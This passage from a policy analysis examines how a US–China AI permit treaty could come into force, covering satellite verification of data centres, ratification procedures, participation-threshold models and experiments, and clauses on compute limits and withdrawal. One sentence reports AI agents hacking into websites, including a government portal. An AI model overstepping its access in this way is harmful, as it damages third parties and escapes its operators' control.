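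Figures for computing power would also date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If entry into force took three years and total capacity grew at either rate, capacity at adoption would make up only 3 to 6 per cent of the total at entry into force. A threshold weighted by each state's share at adoption could therefore give vetoes to the wrong states. Kyoto's fixed baseline worked better because national emissions change slowly.

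The pace of AI development is therefore a reason for a low threshold and a short period between the last necessary ratification and entry into force, but not for a threshold so low that the treaty takes effect before essential states have joined. Negotiating a treaty may also take longer than bringing it into force after adoption. Governments negotiated the High Seas Treaty for nearly two decades before adopting it.

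### Seeing a discharge and seeing a training run

A ship can release iron far from land with no inspector nearby. Satellites can detect the resulting plankton bloom by the change in the water's colour, but natural blooms look much the same. Most people learned of the July 2012 iron release off Canada only when newspapers reported it that October.

Frontier data centres are much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, the size of its cooling equipment, company statements and what is known about its chips. That is 7 per cent of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI. If researchers outside government can estimate this much, intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

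Satellite images show how big a data centre is, but not whether its owner is training a new model or answering questions from users of an old one, since the same chips can do both. To tell the difference, Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later do some of the inspectors' work, but engineers still have to develop them.

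Inspectors would also have to find the chips, and estimates of how many China has are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because information about the country's infrastructure is limited. Epoch AI's estimates of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Trade records offer some clues, such as the $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia that China recorded in 2024 and 2025, when Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

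Outsiders could thus probably detect a new data centre on the scale of Colossus 2, but they could miss smaller sites or a Chinese company's training run on rented chips in a third country. An agreement would need cooperation from the states that host such data centres as well as those that own the chips.

Under the London amendment, each government assesses projects on its own authority and reports to the others. An AI agreement that let foreign inspectors into data centres would demand much more of governments, because it would expose commercial and military secrets. Governments would take longer to consent, and some would refuse. Drafters would have to choose between intrusive checks that few states would accept and lighter checks that rivals would not trust.

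### Where governments and companies stand at the end of 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI safety, but not about a treaty that limits development. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

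Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne, he said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what companies train.

At the same meeting, on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because if he objects only to global rules, he might still accept a deal with China, but if he objects to robust rules, he would probably reject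 permits at home too.

In the same speech, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Earlier in November, according to Reuters, he did not object to guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This leaves some room for an agreement that binds both countries equally, but very little for one that binds the United States first.

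China's public position is more favourable to cooperation. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. But supporting human control in general is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. The country that is behind also gives up less by cooperating, especially if cooperation slows the leader.

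The United Nations has concentrated on research and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a dialogue among governments, which is planned to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can impose binding rules. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States voted against.

That same month, dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit. The declaration calls broadly for secure and trustworthy AI, and its commitments are voluntary. Neither the United States nor China has offered to make its developers wait for permits.

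Some company leaders want AI development to slow down. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competing developers can discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that safety work does not need to wait for the exemption. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. The legal risk gives companies a reason to prefer limits set by governments, which would also bind their competitors.

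No industry asked for the 2013 amendment. For an AI treaty, support from a leading developer could make ratification easier in the United States, but it is unclear how many companies would still support a slower pace if the treaty let foreign inspectors examine their training code.

### How the United States could consent

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. If a treaty required US ratification to enter into force, 34 senators could therefore prevent it from entering into force for any country.

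The president has two other options. One is to ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by ordinary legislation, as they did in 1972 for the interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles. This takes only a majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. The other is an executive agreement based on the president's own powers or on existing law, which is how the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013. All of these methods can bind the country equally under international law.

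An executive agreement would probably be enough for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. But a president would almost certainly need new legislation to set up a permit system that makes private companies seek permission before training a model. Limits on military AI could also require a treaty or an act of Congress, because a 1961 arms control law bars the executive from limiting American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without one.

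The United States can join an agreement faster without a Senate vote, but the commitment is less likely to last. It joined the Paris Agreement this way and later left it. Senate approval often fails, but it shows broader support. A Chinese government deciding whether to stop its own AI developers would want to know whether the Senate had approved the American commitment.

China's procedure is more predictable. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that the leadership wants. Domestic delay is therefore a greater risk in the United States.

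### What the two cases still have in common

In both fields, private projects began before governments had a permit system. AI companies trained and released frontier models while governments were still discussing how to test them. Some harm has already followed. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other AI developers have reported similar incidents.

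Projects built before a treaty takes effect are a greater obstacle to an AI treaty than they were to the amendment, because AI companies have built far more than ocean fertilization companies ever did. A government makes few enemies by banning an iron release before anyone has invested much in it, but one that limits AI training after companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would face strong opposition from their owners, and perhaps claims for compensation.

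Non-binding commitments could also reduce the pressure to ratify an AI treaty, as the 2008 and 2010 resolutions may have done for the amendment. The incident channel, the promise on military decisions and the New Delhi Declaration let leaders show that they are acting on AI without limiting their countries' developers. The evidence for this effect is weak for the London amendment and weaker for AI, because neither leading power was close to a binding agreement that a non-binding one could have displaced.

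Softer commitments could also lead to stronger ones. If American and Chinese officials compared how they test models, they would lay some of the groundwork for a permit treaty, because two governments cannot apply a common standard until they agree on how to measure risk. After the September summit, ABC News reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, had told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Scher and colleagues also include a version of their plan that reaches the full agreement in stages.

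Definitions also become outdated in both fields. The amendment lists ocean fertilization, while most recent projects use other techniques. Draft AI treaties base their definitions on training compute, but smaller models keep improving. According to the Stanford HAI report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks although it is nearly 90 times smaller, partly because its developers chose better training data.

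Even the name of the technology could cause misunderstanding. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems already on sale, while MIRI uses "superintelligence" for future systems that far surpass humans. A US–China agreement on "superintelligence" could therefore cover nearly every AI product or only future systems, and the parties might discover only after ratifying it that they had meant different things.

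## Choosing a threshold for an AI agreement with permits

Even if the United States and China agreed on what a permit treaty should cover, its drafters would still have to decide which states must consent before it takes effect. Economists have studied this choice since the 1990s as "minimum participation rules". Most of their work concerns pollution, but AI raises a similar problem. A state that restrains itself bears the burden of doing so while every state benefits, so each would rather leave restraint to the others.

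### A model with identical states

Suppose that twenty identical states could each limit a dangerous activity. A state that does so bears a cost c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If s states act together, each of them gains:

bs − c

Each state outside the group bears no cost, so it gains bs. This is a simple version of the model in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011).

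Let c = 10 and b = 1. A state that acts alone loses 9. If a group acts together, its members break even when there are c/b of them, here ten, and gain when there are eleven or more. If all twenty states act, each gains 10.

Without a threshold, even a group that benefits its members falls apart. In a group of twelve, each member gains 2, but a member that left would gain 11 because it would still benefit from the restraint of the other eleven. Leaving always saves a member 10 and loses it only 1, so every member wants to leave whatever the others do. In models of environmental treaties from the 1990s, including Scott Barrett's, usually only small groups held together.

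With a threshold of twelve, no state has to act until twelve have joined. If exactly twelve join, each is pivotal, because its departure would release the other eleven from having to act. A member that left would gain nothing, but it gains 2 by staying. A thirteenth state would not join, because joining would cut its gain from 12 to 3. So the agreement forms with twelve members, and the other eight states benefit without acting.

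| Threshold | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Average gain over all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 16 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | No outsiders | 10 |

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why governments that would like to free ride agree to a threshold. In their model, governments first set the threshold and then decide whether to join. The table suggests that governments agree because a state that does not know whether it will end up inside or outside the agreement does better on average with a higher threshold, and a state that expects to stay outside also gains from more members.

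However, a threshold does not guarantee that any state joins. If the threshold is twelve and only three states have joined, a fourth changes nothing by joining, because the agreement still does not start. An outcome where no state joins is therefore also stable, as *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) shows for all the rules it studies. The paper adds that this outcome may be fragile, because a state would lose nothing by joining.

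Real governments do lose something, because they have to draft a law and find time for it in parliament before they can ratify. If this lowers a state's payoff by even 0.1, and the state expects too few others to follow, it does better by waiting. The 2013 amendment fits this pattern. Under its threshold, the 38th state to accept would have a strong reason to do so if it wanted the rules, but the tenth had almost none.

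*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes thresholds as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. Thresholds remove the risk of having to act alone, but not a government's doubt that its own effort will lead to anything.

### What people do in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested their model with 72 people, who played twenty rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, every player started with 10 units of money and could contribute them to the group. Each player's contribution paid all six players an average of 4.5 units each, so a player who contributed alone lost money, but contributors gained if there were at least three of them.

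Each group first voted on how many players had to join before an agreement would take effect, and the most popular number won. The players could see one another's votes and change their own for a minute. They then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. If enough joined, the members had to contribute; otherwise everyone kept their money.

In half the groups, every contribution helped, so the best outcome was for all six players to contribute. In the other half, contributions after the third had no effect, so the best outcome was for three players to contribute and three to free ride.

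| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Rounds in which the group set the best threshold and met it | 68.3% | 23.3% |
| Success rate once the group had set the best threshold | 95.4% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Players who cared only about money would have joined in both cases. When three contributed, each of them earned 13.5, more than the 10 they kept if the agreement failed. But the three who stayed out each earned 23.5. Groups set a threshold of three in 59 rounds and failed to meet it in 31 of them. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues conclude that some people would rather give up money than let others free ride.

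Governments may behave similarly, especially towards rivals. An American president could reject an agreement that made both the United States and China safer if China seemed likely to gain more.

Gerber and colleagues compared three rules in groups of four. Some groups needed all four players for an agreement, some needed three, and some needed all four at first but could try again with a threshold of three if that failed. The weaker rules did not produce more agreements. Overall results were best where groups needed all four players or tried for all four first. But many groups accepted an agreement of three that let the fourth player free ride, which Gerber and colleagues take as evidence that most people do not mind unequal outcomes very much. Both experiments suggest that requiring everyone can work well in a small group, but their results differ on how strongly people object to free riders.

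These results are only a rough guide to treaties. The 72 players formed just twelve groups, they could see one another's choices, and the rules forced members to contribute. No player needed a parliament's approval. An agreement that two states must both accept resembles these experiments much more than one that 38 of 56 states must accept.

The order in which players decide can also matter. In another experiment, reported in *Not It*, McEvoy found that people hurried to opt out when free riding paid more. A player who refuses early leaves the others to reach the threshold. The American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, for example, made Russia's consent essential for the treaty to enter into force.

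### When two states matter most

The assumption that states are identical does not suit frontier AI. Suppose instead that two of the twenty states, the leaders, do nearly all the dangerous work. When a leader exercises restraint, it gives up 10 and every state gains 8. When one of the other eighteen does, it gives up 1 and every state gains 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much an agreement's benefits depend on which states join.

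| Who acts | Number of states | Gain to a leader that acts | Gain to a leader that does not | Gain to each other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders | 2 | 6 | – | 16 |
| One leader | 1 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| The eighteen others | 18 | – | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| One leader and the eighteen others | 19 | −1.1 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Everyone | 20 | 6.9 | – | 15.9 |

Two states are enough for a successful agreement if they are the leaders. But if nineteen of the twenty states join and the missing one is a leader, restraint is not worthwhile for the other leader. A threshold based on the number of states therefore cannot protect a leader unless it requires all twenty.

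The table also understates the danger to a leader that acts alone. If falling behind its rival lowered its result by another 5, it would end up at −7 instead of −2. Each leader therefore needs to know that the other will be bound too.

The other eighteen have little reason to act once the leaders have acted, since each would give up 1 to gain 0.05. The leaders would have to offer them something or threaten them. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition headed by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by using its influence, offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

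Differences between states also affect which threshold they negotiate. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring every country would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may secure a weaker rule that lets it free ride. By contrast, a survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), found that small countries with little bargaining power preferred a high minimum number of members. If thirty governments negotiated an AI treaty, many of them might therefore favour something like a two-thirds rule, even though such a rule would suit the treaty badly.

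In *Flexible Integration*, the economist Bård Harstad treats free riding as the main drawback of letting some states go ahead without the rest. But he calls it extreme to require all states to move together, and finds it generally better to make participation mandatory for some states or to set a minimum number of participants.

### Five rules for one agreement

Suppose that thirty governments, including the United States and China, adopt a treaty under which developers must assess the risks of a large training run and get a permit from their government before starting it. Only the United States and China have frontier developers. The drafters could choose among five rules for entry into force:

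- Two-thirds of the participants must ratify, which means twenty of the thirty.
- Any two states must ratify.
- The United States and China must both ratify.
- At least five states with 60 per cent of the world's frontier computing capacity must ratify.
- The treaty starts in stages. Any five states can provisionally apply the duties to report and assess large training runs. The duty to require permits begins only once the United States and China have both ratified.

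The table uses Epoch AI's estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of AI computing power and China about 10 per cent. Every state is assumed to ratify unless the scenario excludes it, and all the remaining capacity is assumed to be in the other 28 countries, so the table's percentages are upper limits on the share of computing capacity the treaty would cover.

| Rule | The United States stays out | China stays out | Only states without frontier developers join | Who can block permits |
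|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | Starts, 28% | Starts, 90% | Starts, 18% | Any 11 states |
| Any two states | Starts, 28% | Starts, 90% | Starts, 18% | Only 29 states together |
| The United States and China by name | Does not start | Does not start | Does not start | Either of the two |
| 60% of capacity and five states | Does not start | Starts, 90% | Does not start | The United States, or any 26 states |
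| Staged | Assessments only, 28% | Assessments only, 90% | Assessments only, 18% | Either of the two |

The 18 per cent figure makes the third scenario look better than it is. Those states have data centres but train almost no frontier models, so their new permit offices would receive few applications.

The table also treats each government's decision as fixed, but the rule would influence who joins. Under the two-thirds rule, if China ratified, the treaty could bind it as soon as nineteen other states had ratified, even if the United States had not. China and the United States would therefore each wait for the other to ratify. The other 28 governments would have little reason to hurry, and eleven of them could delay the treaty by not ratifying.

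If any two states could bring the treaty into force, two states other than the leader and its rival might already have done so. A leader that ratified would then be bound within weeks, whether or not its rival had joined.

The weighted rule looks better because it prevents a treaty that covers almost nothing from entering into force. However, the treaty could still enter into force with ratifications from the United States and four other states, binding the United States but not China, and opponents in the Senate would point this out. The United States would probably insist that China ratify first or at the same time, which would give China a veto that the text did not. Raising the required share enough to make China's ratification necessary would also give small groups of other states a veto.

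If the treaty names both leading AI countries as states that must ratify before it takes effect, either can safely ratify first, because neither is bound until both have ratified. US senators could vote for the treaty knowing that it would never restrict American companies alone.

The staged rule protects the leaders from one-sided permits in the same way, but it also lets other states start training inspectors, comparing tests and finding out which parts of an assessment are practical. This work would be most useful if the United States and China took part, and they are already discussing how to test models before release. But requiring American companies to carry out assessments might need an act of Congress, so the United States might have to start with voluntary tests.

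The staged rule's weakness is that governments might never get beyond assessments. Provisional application did not discourage states from accepting the carbon dioxide export amendment, but they had a commercial reason to accept it. AI companies would have little commercial reason to ask for permits.

### Whether to name the leading states

The main argument for naming the United States and China is that a permit treaty would probably fail if either stayed out, so naming them mostly formalises their existing power to block it. Without the United States, the treaty would cover at most 28 per cent of computing capacity, and China would have little reason to stop its own developers. The United States, in turn, would be unlikely to accept permits if China stayed out.

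A list of two also avoids much of what went wrong with the test ban, whose 44 named states include several that had no part in the original nuclear arms race. Every government added to the list gains a veto. Taiwan and the Netherlands, for example, are important to the supply of chips, but its parties could seek their cooperation without requiring their consent for the treaty to enter into force.

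The argument against a formal veto is that it invites bargaining. Once one leading country had ratified, the other could ask for a weaker treaty or for concessions on trade, as Russia did over Kyoto. A government could also support the text in public and then leave it unratified for years. In the United States, a minority of the Senate could block ratification even if the president supported it.

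A list of names also becomes outdated. A third country might develop frontier models before the treaty took effect, but its consent would not be required. Or one of the two might fall so far behind that its veto no longer made sense.

For permits, the case for naming both countries seems stronger. A treaty that restricted only one would put that country at a large disadvantage, and its government seems unlikely to agree to this. Giving each a veto therefore prevents very little that would otherwise happen. This could change if a serious accident persuaded one country to stop regardless of what the other did, but that country could then restrict its own developers by national law without waiting for the treaty.

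Naming the two countries in the threshold would do more harm for reporting and assessment. Britain can learn something from testing models with Japan even if China is absent, and neither Britain nor Japan gives up much by doing so. A veto over this work would hold back willing states for no good reason, so it makes sense to set a different threshold for these duties than for permits.

A fallback that let the ratifying states start the permit system without a missing leader after a certain time could easily make matters worse, though some drafters might want one. In the model with two leaders, each gains 6 if both act, but a leader that stays out while its rival acts gains 8. If China expected the fallback to bind the United States alone, it would have a reason to wait. Players in the experiment by Gerber and colleagues faced a similar temptation when they had a second chance. A player who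 refused at first might earn 2.2 times the starting money by free riding later, compared with 1.6 times if all four joined at once. The second chance did not lead to more agreements.

A fallback should therefore never put one leader under the permit duty without the other. It could instead let the states that have ratified strengthen their assessments, or negotiate a new condition for permits.

### Clauses that support the threshold

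#### A fixed denominator

A two-thirds rule for the thirty governments should be written as a fixed requirement of twenty ratifications, with newcomers' ratifications counting towards it. If the threshold instead rose with membership, as it does under the London Protocol, ten new participants would raise it to 27. Later amendments should also need a fixed number of ratifications, since a treaty that enters into force easily can still become very hard to change as its membership grows.

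#### Faster updates to technical limits

Limits on training compute need frequent changes, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, although both were close to the frontier in 2025. A treaty that required permits only above 10²⁶ operations, at least 20 times those estimates, would not have covered either model.

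Developers publish so little about training that confident estimates exist for only some models. Regulators would therefore need records from the developers to tell which models exceed a limit.

If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by about a quarter in 100 days, the time that an opt-out change to a London Protocol annex takes. In three years it falls 27-fold:

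3³ = 27

If an opt-in procedure took three years, a new limit would therefore be badly outdated on the day it took effect. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments. An AI treaty could do the same for changes to its compute limits, while keeping the opt-in procedure for new duties.

A normal opt-out rule would still cause trouble between rivals, because a state that objects to a change is not bound by it. If China objected to a lower limit, American companies would need permits for training runs that Chinese companies could do without them. Changes to the limit should therefore bind both countries or neither. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, since its technical body can change definitions unless the council led by the United States and China vetoes them.

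However, a veto would also let either leader preserve an outdated limit. To prevent this, the treaty could lower the limit automatically each year, for example to a third of its previous level, unless both leaders agreed to stop. The limit would then stay up to date without further decisions, whereas the yearly conference in Miotti's draft would have to decide on each change. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the limit could fall too fast and catch harmless projects. Regular tests of models trained just below the limit, which Scher and colleagues also propose, would help the parties correct the limit.

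#### Trade measures

A threshold gives states a reason to join only until enough have joined to meet it. Trade measures can give the remaining states a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-parties did. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz, 2024) proposes using them in climate policy.

To see how this works, return to the twenty identical states and suppose that members stop trading with outsiders. Each lost trading partner costs a state 1. If sixteen states are members, each of them gains 2:

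16 − 10 − 4 = 2

Each outsider benefits from the restraint of sixteen states but loses trade with all sixteen, so it gains nothing. If it joined as the seventeenth member, it would gain 4:

17 − 10 − 3 = 4

The outsiders therefore want to join, and once all twenty are in, none wants to leave. But if the ban began with only five members, each would lose 20, because it would give up trade with fifteen states. The threshold protects early members from this loss by delaying the ban until the group is large enough to attract the others.

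For AI, the most obvious measure is to sell advanced chips only to parties. This could persuade states that want data centres but have no frontier developers to join. It would put less pressure on China, which already has limited access to the best chips. Offering China better access in return for inspections might work better, although American officials would object that the chips could help it catch up if the treaty failed.

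Trade measures would work even less well against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chip-making machines, but they are very unlikely to do this to a country they rely on for defence. Chip controls can therefore help bring other countries into an agreement once the two leading countries have made one, but they probably cannot get those two to agree.

#### Deadlines

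A deadline can make it harder for governments to put off ratifying indefinitely. If the permit duty had not taken effect eighteen months after adoption, the treaty could call a conference and require each participant to report what it had done to ratify. The test ban's conferences show that such meetings alone cannot make an unwilling state ratify. They would be more useful for finding out whether a government was unwilling or merely slow.

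The first stage could also expire after three years unless its members renewed it, so that assessments could not become a permanent substitute for permits by default. An expiry date for the permits would be riskier. Finke points out that developers who expected limits to end could use the remaining time to prepare for faster work, and that interest groups would know when to lobby against renewal.

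The permit duty should begin soon after both leaders have ratified, perhaps within thirty days. Governments could realistically meet that deadline only if they had already set up their permit offices and listed the data centres they would inspect, which the first stage would give them time to do.

#### Withdrawal

A threshold does not protect a party after entry into force, so each leader needs another safeguard in case its rival leaves. In the model with two leaders, a state that gained 6 would lose 2 if it continued alone. The treaty could let either leader suspend its permit duty on the day the other's withdrawal takes effect. This would also make ratification easier, because neither government would have to trust the other to stay.

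Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. This would let a party react quickly to a new competitor, but give the others little time to respond if that party were the one planning to race ahead. The twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the other parties more warning, though a government determined to leave might ignore the notice period.

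Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's large chip clusters. This would make it much harder to gain from leaving the agreement. It would also let a rival shut down data centres that hospitals, banks and perhaps the armed forces depend on, so neither government is likely to accept it soon.
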